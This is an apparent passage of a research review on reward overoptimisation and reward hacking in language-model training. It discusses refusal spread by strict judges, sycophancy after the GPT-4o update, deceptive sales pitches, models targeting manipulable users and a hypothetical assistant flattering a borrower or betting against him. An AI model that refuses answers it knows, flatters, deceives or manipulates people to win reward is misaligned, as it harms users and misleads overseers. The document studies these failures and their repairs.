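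The damage can be worse when the errors depend on welfare. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the largest errors occur where welfare is lowest, and maximising the reward drives welfare to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which welfare falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of welfare. For this to happen, extreme errors only need to be most common among the worst outcomes. Financial advice could have this problem if the schemes most likely to ruin a borrower are also the hardest for judges to evaluate.

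### Overoptimisation in experiments

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the rise and fall carefully. Human labels cost too much for an experiment this large, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of replies to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised language models against these proxies. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

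They measured optimisation by the distance d, the square root of the drift from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

picking the best of n replies: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

In the formula for picking the best reply, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted a run with n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which delays the fall in gold score. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The drift penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given amount of drift, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. They attributed the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the proxies' training data, because normally distributed noise alone would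 not have stopped the gold score from rising.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in newer methods, which learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods' results, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of replies did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

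Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply what Gao and colleagues could not, a rule for how the attainable gain depends on the amount of data. In their model, the gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the drift allowed. Each tenfold increase in data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of drift, and optimising beyond that risks exploiting the proxy's errors. They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, barely more than log M itself at 99.0. Both were far better than √M, at 80.3. The value of extra comparisons evidently diminishes fast, even if the exact curve is uncertain.

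Both gold-model experiments use a model's score as the goal, so they can't detect a gap between what raters prefer and what is good for them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as their main limitation. If the gold model had reflected the tastes of the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment, its score might never have fallen, even under a policy that left people worse off.

### What the reward leaves out

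Welfare can fall as the reward rises, even without noise. Suppose the assistant can choose how much of a loan's risk to move onto the borrower's sister. Moving x units of risk benefits the borrower by 4√x and harms his sister by x, but the reward measures only his benefit.

| Risk moved to the sister | Reward (his benefit) | Her loss | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
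| 25 | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| 100 | 40 | 100 | −60 |

The first few units do more good than harm, so an early check of total welfare would find that training was working.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, welfare depends on several attributes of the world and rises with each, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. The reward is fixed, rises with the attributes it includes and omits at least one. As the system optimises until the reward approaches its upper limit, welfare eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for welfare. The second is that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns like those in the table are a typical way to meet the first condition.

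Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total welfare ended up below its starting point whichever two of the four the reward included. The theorem doesn't apply if the system has to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, or if people keep revising the reward as conditions change. In the loan case, the sister's losses are also limited to what she has, though losing her house would still be a serious harm.

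### Is any proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a designer can be certain that raising a proxy will never lower the true reward. They call the two rewards hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that chooses which of three equally valuable rooms to clean. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because a set of rooms never earns more than a more valuable set. Rewarding it for the attic alone is unsafe, because cleaning only the attic then earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. Similarly, if a reply either helps or doesn't help each of three people, and always by the same amount, a panel can safely leave out one of them but not two.

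This safety disappears when policies can randomise, as language models do. Suppose three replies have welfare of 0, 1 and 3 and earn rewards of 0, 2 and 3, so that the reward ranks them correctly. A policy that sends the worst and best replies equally often averages 1.5 on both measures. A policy that always sends the middle reply has a welfare of 1 but earns a reward of 2, so the reward favours the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that, on any set of policies that contains every small variation around one of its members, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. For the three replies, a reward that isn't constant would have to equal welfare multiplied by a positive number, plus or minus a fixed amount.

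For a finite set of policies, they proved that there is always a safe proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this result, which fails when the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) all lie on one line. The paper also extends the analysis to simulators, such as the one that showed the outcome of a purchase to Liang and colleagues' judge. If policies can change over time without restriction and are not all equally good in reality, a simulator either ranks them all exactly as reality does, treats them all as equal, or ranks some pair the wrong way round. Restricting the developer to a finite set of policies gives no general guarantee for simulators.

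The definition is strict, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. In the three-reply example, full training would still end at the best reply, which has both the highest reward and the highest welfare. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test, which counts a policy as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than the starting policy. By that test, the judge with the glitch causes no reward hacking even at 10,000 replies, although all the gains have gone.

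### Must the reward be exact?

In the forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant argues that a reward is good enough if it is approximately right everywhere. This is true because, if the reward never differs from welfare by more than ε, the highest-scoring reply is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The danger comes from a reward that is accurate on average but far off in a few places, because training pushes the model toward those places. The other participant replies that ordinary cases go wrong too, and recalls that a resolution to read more pages a day led only to reading easier books.

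They also disagree about what a system learns from ratings. One predicts that a system trained hard on ratings will learn to pursue the ratings themselves, including by fooling the rater. The other points out that training rewards being good as well as looking good, which should make drastic deception less likely. Neither has an experiment that settles the question.

### Changing the person who judges

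El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system that alters its user's tastes. At each of 100 steps, the system recommends an item, and the user asks for more or less of some quality. The request depends on both the user's lasting taste and what the system has already shown. The measure used to choose among systems had the correct lasting taste but gave it ten times too much weight relative to past recommendations.

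Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure correlated with true satisfaction at 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best version reached 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this as a simple illustration, not as proof that deployed systems behave this way. But it shows why a panel fitted to people's answers before deployment may be a poor way to evaluate an assistant that talks to them for a year.

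### Do traders correct the errors?

Without experiments, we can only infer how these failures would affect markets. A market's supporters can argue that a wrong price attracts traders who profit by correcting it. Suppose the policy has found a reply that fools most traders, so that a contract with a 50 per cent chance of paying $1 sells for 80 cents. Under Hanson's logarithmic rule with b = 100, a trader who knows the true chance can expect to gain about $22 by correcting the price, compared with $2 for the 10-cent error in the earlier example. The large errors that training finds are therefore the most profitable to correct. One such trader with $47 to risk can correct the price alone, whereas one clear-sighted judge on a panel of nine can remove only a ninth of the panel's error.

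Good traders also allow for noise. Suppose a plain reply looks 2 points better than average, with an error variance of 0.5, and a baffling one looks 3 points better, with an error variance of 2. If welfare has a variance of 1 and the noise is normal, the expected gains are 1.33 for the plain reply and 1.00 for the baffling one. These traders would rank the plain reply first, while a panel that averaged raw scores would choose the baffling one.

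For a pricing error to be corrected, a trader has to notice it before the developer uses the price, expect the contract to settle, and stand to earn enough to make the trade worthwhile. Errors can persist when traders share them, as they often would if they all ran on similar language models. The policy also keeps producing new kinds of reply, so what traders learned from past errors may be out of date.

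Even perfect traders can only make the price match what the contract will pay, and that payment may not match the borrower's welfare. A policy that can influence settlement can exploit this. Suppose a contract pays 10 cents for each point of the borrower's rating of the advice a year later, and he would otherwise give it a 6. The assistant sends him a cheerful message every month about how well he is managing, and he gives the advice an 8, though neither he nor his sister is any better off. The contract is now worth 80 cents instead of 60. If it trades at 70 cents, a trader who sees through the messages makes 10 cents by buying and loses 10 by selling. Better-informed traders therefore push the price up, which increases the policy's reward for manipulating the rating.

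Sending a randomly chosen reply wouldn't help, because the messages do cause the higher rating. Settling the market on bank records would make flattery useless, but the assistant could still improve the borrower's records at his sister's expense.

An assistant that keeps its trading profits has a worse incentive. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 if a borrower misses a payment. An assistant whose advice decides the outcome could buy the contract, recommend a loan the borrower can't afford, and make 80 cents. Traders who expected this might raise the price to 95 cents, but then the assistant could sell the contract, give good advice, and keep the 95 cents. It can profit at almost any price as long as the market maker will trade with it.

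## What happened when models were trained on such rewards?

A company that sells through an AI model can train it on the messages that win customers, and has less reason to check whether they are true. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used simulated audiences to test whether such training makes a model less honest. "Moloch's Bargain" is their term for achieving competitive success by sacrificing honesty and safety.

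### Competing for a simulated audience

The experiment used two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Each wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The models were instructed to stay faithful to the product description, candidate's biography or article they were given, and wrote two versions for each one. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played 20 people, each with a short character profile, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read both versions, commented on them and chose one to buy, vote for or like.

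El and Zou trained the models on these reactions in two ways. In the first, a model learned to imitate the version that most of the audience chose. In the second, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. Each model trained on 1,024 sources per job. The audience then compared the trained model's messages about 1,024 new sources with the untrained model's messages.

If training had made no difference, the trained model would have won about half of these contests. In sales, Llama won 56.3 per cent after training on choices and 55.9 per cent after training on choices and comments. Qwen hardly improved in sales, winning 50.1 and 50.5 per cent, but it won 57.5 per cent of the social media contests after training on choices and comments. The remaining gains were between 2 and 6 percentage points.

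GPT-4o then checked the messages for harm. The table gives the percentage it flagged.

| Flagged messages (%) | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, choices | Qwen, choices and comments | Llama, untrained | Llama, choices | Llama, choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
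| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Posts encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

All the rates rose except that of disinformation in Llama's posts. That rate fell with both kinds of training, although the trained model won more contests than before.

El and Zou's abstract is a poor guide to these results because it pairs figures from different models and methods. It sets a 6.3 per cent increase in sales beside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3-point gain came from Llama trained on choices, whose deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7 per cent. The 14.0 per cent rise came from Llama trained on choices and comments. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rises in populism and disinformation. The same figures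 appear in the paper's 2026 listing by ICML, a machine-learning conference.

The most dramatic number, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, does belong with the gain quoted beside it. After Qwen was trained on choices and comments, the rate of disinformation in its posts rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, so it remained uncommon despite the large relative increase.

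"Disinformation" also had a narrow meaning. GPT-4o flagged any figure that was not in the source, whether or not it was true. One flagged post said that a bombing in Pakistan had killed 80 people, while the article said at least 78. The populism check looked for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which a candidate may use sincerely. El and Zou validated the checks by labelling 20 messages for each by hand. Their labels matched GPT-4o's on 18 of 20 messages for four checks, and on 16 for unsafe encouragement.

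The evidence on sales is weaker than the abstract suggests. Llama's 14.0 per cent rise in misleading pitches amounts to three or four extra in 1,024. El and Zou averaged three runs of the check. In two of them, GPT-4o flagged 2.54 per cent of pitches both before and after training, so the entire rise came from the other run. The evidence for Qwen's rise in disinformation is much stronger, because the rise was nearly the same size in all three runs.

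The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and misleading pitches again became more common in every case, but the other three measures fell in seven of twelve cases. How a designer describes a panel's members may therefore affect which harms appear.

### What the audience could not check

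The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not catch false claims. One trained model advertised a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description did not mention silicone. A real customer could have read other reviews or returned the case. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims and so reduce the problem.

The comparisons did not include a model trained on randomly chosen messages, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from further training on the model's own writing. Qwen's sales pitches suggest that the further training matters. After Qwen was trained on the audience's choices, the share of its pitches that were misleading rose by more than half, but the audience preferred the trained model only 50.1 per cent of the time, so the added deception apparently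 brought almost no extra sales.

Real people took part only after training. El and Zou paid participants to compare pitches for 49 products, and 38 of them passed the attention checks. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), they said the trained Llama's pitch would make them more likely to buy. The simulated audience had preferred that model's pitches 55.9 per cent of the time.

This is encouraging evidence that a simulated panel can predict what people find persuasive, although the statistical test treats the 925 choices as independent when each person made about 24 of them. The experiment provides little evidence about deception because, at the rate measured using GPT-4o, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading, so people were mostly choosing between honest descriptions. They bought nothing and never learned whether a description was accurate. No voters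 or social media users took part, so the experiment can't show that a trained model would win real votes or that its messages would leave anyone worse off.

### How a judge's doubt became a refusal

It is hard to say whether an audience was wrong to prefer one speech to another. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used trivia questions instead, so they knew which verdicts were mistaken and could track how those mistakes affected a model in training.

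Across 814 training runs, the researchers taught two models, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), to answer a question or say "I don't know". The graders included the answer key, five openly available language models of roughly the same size as the two being trained, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders whose errors the researchers placed by hand. An answer received a reward of 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" received 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

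Each small judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and the researchers set the threshold above which it was rewarded. With the threshold at 0.5, a judge built on another Qwen model rewarded about half of Llama's wrong answers on one set of questions. Because guesses were rewarded so often, Llama never learned to say "I don't know". Yue and Vance raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35 per cent of the untrained student's answers.

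At this setting, the judge accepted an answer from Llama only if it gave the answer a probability above 0.98. It rejected the answer that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

Of the 750 training questions, 17 were about the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama answered twelve of these correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of the twelve answers. Yue and Vance then tested it on the capitals of 270 other former states. Llama could name 187 of these capitals before training, but afterwards it answered "I don't know" for 98 per cent of those 187. It still answered nearly all the questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers prevented it from writing "I don't know", it gave the correct answer to 94 per cent of the questions it had refused, so it had not forgotten most of these capitals.

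Strict grading explains some of this. The researchers graded with the answer key but rejected correct answers at random until the student abstained about as often, and Llama then refused roughly half of the former capitals. To isolate the effect of the particular verdicts, they copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the twelve known former capitals in the training set. The table shows how many of the unseen former capitals the students then refused.

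| Correct former capitals rejected in training | Qwen refused | Llama refused |
|---|---|---|
| None of 12 | 15% | 31% |
| 4 of 12 | 41% | 85% |
| 8 of 12 | 81% | 91% |
| All 12 | 76% | 97% |

Four mistaken verdicts among 750 questions were thus enough to make Llama stop answering most questions on a subject it knew. Llama also refused more than its judges rejected, including 62 to 95 per cent, depending on the judge, of the former capitals that a strict judge would have accepted.

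### What the averages hid

The strict judges' students refused 25.5 correct answers per 100 new questions, while students of equally strict graders with random errors refused 26.6. Because these totals were about the same, a developer looking only at overall results could easily have missed that the judges had concentrated the refusals in certain subjects.

The problem also appeared at a more moderate setting, where the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Students of two of the four judges tested at this setting refused 42 and 38 per cent of the former capitals they had known, while students of the other two refused only 3 and 7 per cent. A developer would have to break down the results by subject to find out which kind of judge they had, because the overall results looked good. Llama gave only a third as many wrong answers as under the lenient threshold and earned nearly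 the same score by the true answers.

The refusals extended beyond questions about former capitals. On new questions that asked which country a place was in, models trained on the strict judges' grades refused 83 per cent of those that Llama had previously answered correctly and with almost no variation. Models trained with equally strict graders that made random errors refused 42 per cent, and models trained with the answer key refused 3 per cent.

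Other errors did much less damage on new questions. On the training questions, a judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was only 3 points. The student had mostly memorised which wrong answer was rewarded on each question. General preferences about style, however, carried over. In all eight runs with a grader that rewarded long answers, the student also wrote longer answers to new questions.

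The danger with a panel on financial advice would be that its members mildly doubt a whole kind of reply, such as advice to negotiate with a lender before missing a payment. An assistant might then learn never to suggest negotiating, even to borrowers for whom it is the best option, and its average score could remain respectable. Yue and Vance did not test open-ended advice. In one attempt with a different task, refusing requests, the judges' rejections did not cluster by category, so that experiment couldn't show whether a cluster would spread.

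### Why five judges did little better

Averaging can remove a doubt that only one judge has, but not a mistake that most of them share, and Kohli's nine judges had already shown that language models often make the same mistakes. Yue and Vance found that training with a panel of five judges led to about as many refusals as training with a single strict judge. The panel decided by majority and again accepted 35 per cent of answers. It rejected eleven of the twelve known former capitals for Qwen and ten for Llama. When tested on former capitals that they had known before training but had not seen during it, Qwen refused to answer 85 per cent of the time and Llama 95 per cent. With the single strict judge, the figures were 82 and 98 per cent.

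The panel was better than its members at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but this did not help because the threshold made it reject most answers, and the judges agreed about which correct ones seemed least certain. With a looser threshold that rewarded about as many wrong answers as single judges did at a moderate setting, the panel would have rejected two of the twelve for Qwen and four for Llama, while single judges rejected four to eight. The researchers did not train a student with that version, but it suggests that a developer could use a panel's extra accuracy to accept more correct answers instead of only to be strict.

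### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

One grader used neither a judge nor an answer key. Before training, Yue and Vance had each student model answer every question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, they treated that answer as correct during training. Otherwise, they rewarded the model only for saying "I don't know".

Across both students and three sets of questions, this earned almost the same true score as training on the answer key. The average was 0.2 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.1 points below to 0.7 above. It also preserved most of the answers that strict judges had suppressed:

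| Grader | Known former capitals refused by Qwen | By Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Student's own majority answer | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen judge, lenient | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, strict | 82% | 98% |
| Majority of five judges, strict | 85% | 95% |

The method worked because the students mainly learned when to trust an answer they could already produce, and their own consistency was a good guide to that. Training taught them little about which facts were true. Graders that knew the answers corrected only about one extra answer per hundred new questions.

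Consistency is a worse guide when a model is confidently wrong. In one of the six combinations, Qwen's answers to a set of trivia questions were right half the time only when 29 of its 32 attempts agreed. Requiring 20 to agree rewarded too many errors, and the model scored 3.4 points lower than it did when trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 corrected this, but choosing the right number takes some questions with known answers. Models graded by Sonnet, a better grader, still scored 2.0 points higher on average than those trained on their own majority answers.

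An answer key can also fail. On one set of questions, the key checked for particular strings of text and rejected more than a third of the correct answers. Four of the six Qwen student models trained with this key ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. A market that settled contracts by a similarly crude rule would have the same weakness, even if its traders accurately predicted how the rule would settle them.

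A model's agreement with itself still does not measure welfare. If an assistant recommends a family guarantee in 25 of 32 replies, the majority answer shows only what it usually recommends. Training on that answer would make the recommendation more common, even if the guarantee was unfair to the person giving it.

### Approval from users

Real users could supply judgments that a simulated panel misses, but training on their approval gives a model an incentive to please them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this incentive with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Even when only 2 per cent of those users would reward harmful encouragement, a model learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

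OpenAI encountered a less selective version of the problem with real users after it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later.

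Users' ratings were part of the cause. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, and that the changes weakened the influence of its main reward. The company still considered the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

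Besides adding the ratings, the update changed how the model used memory and recent data, according to an OpenAI passage that Willison (2025) reproduces. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. Without a version that differed only in the use of ratings, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

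*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off" before its release, but users in a trial comparing it with the old version responded favourably, which persuaded OpenAI to proceed. The trial relied on users' immediate approval, which was also part of what the company had trained the model to win, and it missed problems that complaints revealed after the release.

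### Training on clicks

Clicks record what people do rather than what they say. Meta used them to train AdLlama, a model that rewrites Facebook advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the training and a large trial with real advertisers.

Facebook's advertisers often run several texts with the same image and intended audience. The researchers compared such texts in past campaigns and treated the one with more clicks per view as the winner. In effect, thousands of people had judged each text by clicking or scrolling past. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, just as RLHF does with raters' choices, and then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. They also had to penalise length, because the model otherwise wrote advertisements that were too long.

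The trial lasted ten weeks and covered 34,849 US advertisers. Some received AdLlama, and the rest received a model trained only to imitate good examples. Both tools suggested new versions of an advertiser's text, and the advertiser decided which to use. Those with AdLlama received 6.7 per cent more clicks per view, or about 3.3 clicks per 100 views rather than 3.1. The 95 per cent interval implied by the standard error is roughly 0.7 to 13 per cent, so the effect is fairly clearly positive, though its size is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more versions of their advertisements, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that the advertisers liked its suggestions.

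This is strong evidence that training on past behaviour can change later behaviour outside a laboratory. But a click is two steps away from welfare. The researchers describe clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which they would have preferred to measure but which are too rare to give a clear signal. A purchase, in turn, may not be good for the buyer. A loan advertisement that promises "cash today" and leaves out the interest rate might attract many clicks from people who would be better off without the loan.

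The main text reports no check on whether the advertisements became less truthful, and no measure of whether the people who clicked were glad they had. The trial therefore can't show whether AdLlama's gain in clicks came with a loss of truthfulness, as the gains of El and Zou's models did. Advertisers could reject a suggestion, which gave some protection against false claims, but they also stood to gain from false claims that worked. The people who saw the advertisements could respond only by clicking or not clicking.

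### What simulated and real audiences reward

In these studies, simulated and real audiences both rewarded whatever appealed to them when they chose. El and Zou's simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitches about as often as real people did, so a more realistic simulation might have produced much the same pitches. If a pitch makes up an attractive material for a product and neither audience can check the claim, neither has a reason to penalise it.

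Model judges can also reject answers for reasons that no real audience would share. One judge rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic, an answer few people would object to, because it was slightly uncertain and the threshold was strict. A developer could find this error by checking which correct answers the judge rejects. Sonnet did not make the error in this test, so stronger judges may make it less often.

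Real audiences have an advantage over the simulated ones because they live with what they chose. Customers can return a watch case, and ChatGPT's users could complain about an assistant they had rated favourably in a trial. Their later reactions help training only if they become part of the reward. Meta's click data included nothing from after the click, and OpenAI's users had to complain outside the rating system that had helped cause the problem.

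A simulated audience can have the same advantage if the designer shows it the consequences. Liang and colleagues did this when they trained the more useful of their shopping assistants, and Koster and colleagues' simulated voters imitated people who had already played under the rules they were judging. But a real person who clicks on a loan advertisement and a simulated one who picks the better pitch both decide before the first payment is due. Neither has to ask the sister who would guarantee the loan.

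## Which repairs have been tested?

Researchers have trained models with some of the proposed fixes for these faults, tested others only on scoring, and supported the rest only with proofs. Nearly all of this work concerns raters and panels. Apparently no one has yet trained a model using the comparable ideas for markets, which are random audits and recursive inspection.

### Showing the judge what happened next

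A person who rates advice at the end of a chat has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice influences that prediction. An assistant can therefore raise its rating by making people too optimistic. Liang and colleagues used a method they call hindsight simulation to remove this incentive from the more useful of their two shopping assistants. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. A language model, used as a "world model", then simulates what the customer would discover afterwards, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution. The simulated customer compares two such episodes only after learning this, and its choices of the better episode are used to train the assistant.

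This separates approval from outcome if the assistant's claims affect the simulated outcome only through what the customer buys. The world model may still be wrong about televisions, but the assistant can't make it more wrong by exaggerating, so exaggeration isn't rewarded. One way to meet this condition is to leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

In the study with real shoppers, customers of the hindsight-trained assistant rated it as highly after learning whether their purchase met the requirement (3.71 out of 5) as before, while customers of the assistant trained on immediate ratings lowered their ratings. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 23 per cent for the hindsight-trained assistant and 64 per cent for the other. The study used only ten shopping scenarios, with replies written in advance. Hindsight training also helped somewhat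 beyond shopping. On a general test of whether models make things up, it raised the average score from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings lowered it to 0.43.

The simulator didn't have to be very good. In simulated shopping, scored from −1 to 1, customers of a 7-billion-parameter assistant trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.71. Hindsight from a 70-billion-parameter world model raised the average to 0.18, and hindsight from the assistant's own small model raised it to 0.12. But the simulator only had to indicate whether a product had a feature. For the loan, it would have to predict whether the borrower keeps his job and what happens to his sister if he doesn't. If it always predicts that borrowers will cope, training will reward advice to borrow.

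The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if each period counts γ times as much as the one before, a judge who sees only the first m periods misses at most γ^m of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. If each month counts 90 per cent as much as the last, a judge who sees one year could miss up to 28 per cent of that difference, and one who sees three years could miss up to about 2 per cent. The proof assumes that the outcomes shown are correct. Even with perfect hindsight, a simulated borrower judges only his own position, so a separate judge has to assess his sister's.

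### Refreshing a proxy as it wears out

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy learns to write replies unlike those the model was trained on, even if the model was trained on better verdicts. A developer can respond by going back to the experts. Ye and Benton (2026) tested a repeated cycle in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained a policy against a proxy until the proxy was overoptimised, collected new written judgements of the policy's current output, updated the proxy and resumed training.

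The "expert" was a stronger language model. In one task, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 judged them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned a first experiment for proposed AI alignment research projects, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the plans. Each proxy was built on the same model as the policy it graded.

Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the plans, but used on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. The table shows how much of that gain the other methods recovered and how many fewer judgements they needed.

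| How the proxy was updated | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never (training stopped at its best point) | 8% | 39% |
| New grading instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on less data | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The version with new instructions was the only one that updated the proxy in response to overoptimisation. Ye and Benton collected 100 expert judgements after every 50 training steps and rewrote the instructions once the expert's score had fallen. This worked poorly after the first rewrite, and on the research plans it was no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. They found that a policy that had learned to exploit the proxy was hard to correct. The fine-tuned versions updated the proxy at fixed intervals of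 250 to 800 steps, whether or not overoptimisation had occurred.

On the stories, a proxy trained to predict only the expert's score was overoptimised within 200 steps of every update. A proxy trained on the expert's written comments as well as the score lasted much longer before this happened, and training on the comments alone worked just as well. This suggests that a developer who consults real borrowers should ask them for reasons as well as ratings.

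The experiment covered two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, so the exact savings are uncertain. Fresh judgements will also contain any mistake the expert keeps making. For loan advice, the most useful judgements would arrive a year later, by which time the policy they describe may be long out of date.

### Asking the people whom the simulation gets wrong

A developer who can collect only some real answers must decide whom to ask. Simulated panels predict some people much less accurately than others, so asking people at random may waste questions on those whose answers the model can already predict. Ding and colleagues propose welfare-aware preference acquisition, which allocates the budget according to an explicit welfare function.

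A base model first guesses which of two replies each person would prefer, for every comparison in the training data. Replacing a guess with the person's own answer removes its error. Each person's "utility" is

u = 1 − (average squared error of the labels used for that person)

Three other models estimate where the guesses are likely to be wrong. The method then repeatedly picks the question with the largest estimated gain in welfare, which is roughly

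(expected fall in the person's average error) × w × (u + 0.5)^(ρ−1)

Here w is the priority the developer gives the person, and a lower ρ gives more weight to people whom the model predicts badly. The main tests set ρ to either 1, which gives them no extra weight, or −5. At −5, the same improvement counts more than four times as much for a sister with a utility of 0.6 as for a brother with a utility of 0.9.

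"Welfare" in this method measures the quality of people's labels, not how well their lives go. If the borrower wants a ruinous loan and the data record this accurately, his utility is 1, the maximum.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets, revealing stored labels as if people had answered. The training data were synthetic preferences of invented personas. For the African personas, with ρ at −5, revealing true labels for the 20 per cent of comparisons the method chose raised average utility from 81.9 to 90.2 out of 100. Choosing comparisons at random raised it to 85.5. For the worst-served tenth, average utility rose from 77.1 to 87.1 with the method and to 81.8 with random choice.

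Across four collections, policies trained on these labels achieved 75 to 86 per cent of the improvement in predicting preferences that a full set of true labels would have brought. A rival method achieved 50 to 59 per cent, but the two methods differed by at most about half a point out of 100. In a small blind test, 13 people ranked replies from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) by how well they suited a persona. The average rank was 2.30 for this method, 2.31 for a policy trained on all the true labels and 2.75 for random selection.

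The welfare weights strongly affected which personas received questions. With ρ at 1, doubling the priority of a chosen tenth of the personas gave them more than a third of the questions. The weights had much less effect on the trained policies. The researchers compared four settings in two collections, and no measure of how well a policy predicted the personas in its training data varied by more than 0.13 points. A developer who gives the sister priority when collecting data therefore can't assume that the assistant will serve her better.

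### Panels with a broken judge

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) describes judges that fail outright, either by giving nearly everything top marks or by producing unreadable output that the software records as zero. On one multilingual dataset, the smallest judge tested produced unreadable output 33 per cent of the time. If a panel of three averages its scores, one bad score can move the result by up to a third of the scale, or by any amount if the software accepts scores outside the scale. Adding judges that fail in the same way and at the same rate doesn't remove the average bias.

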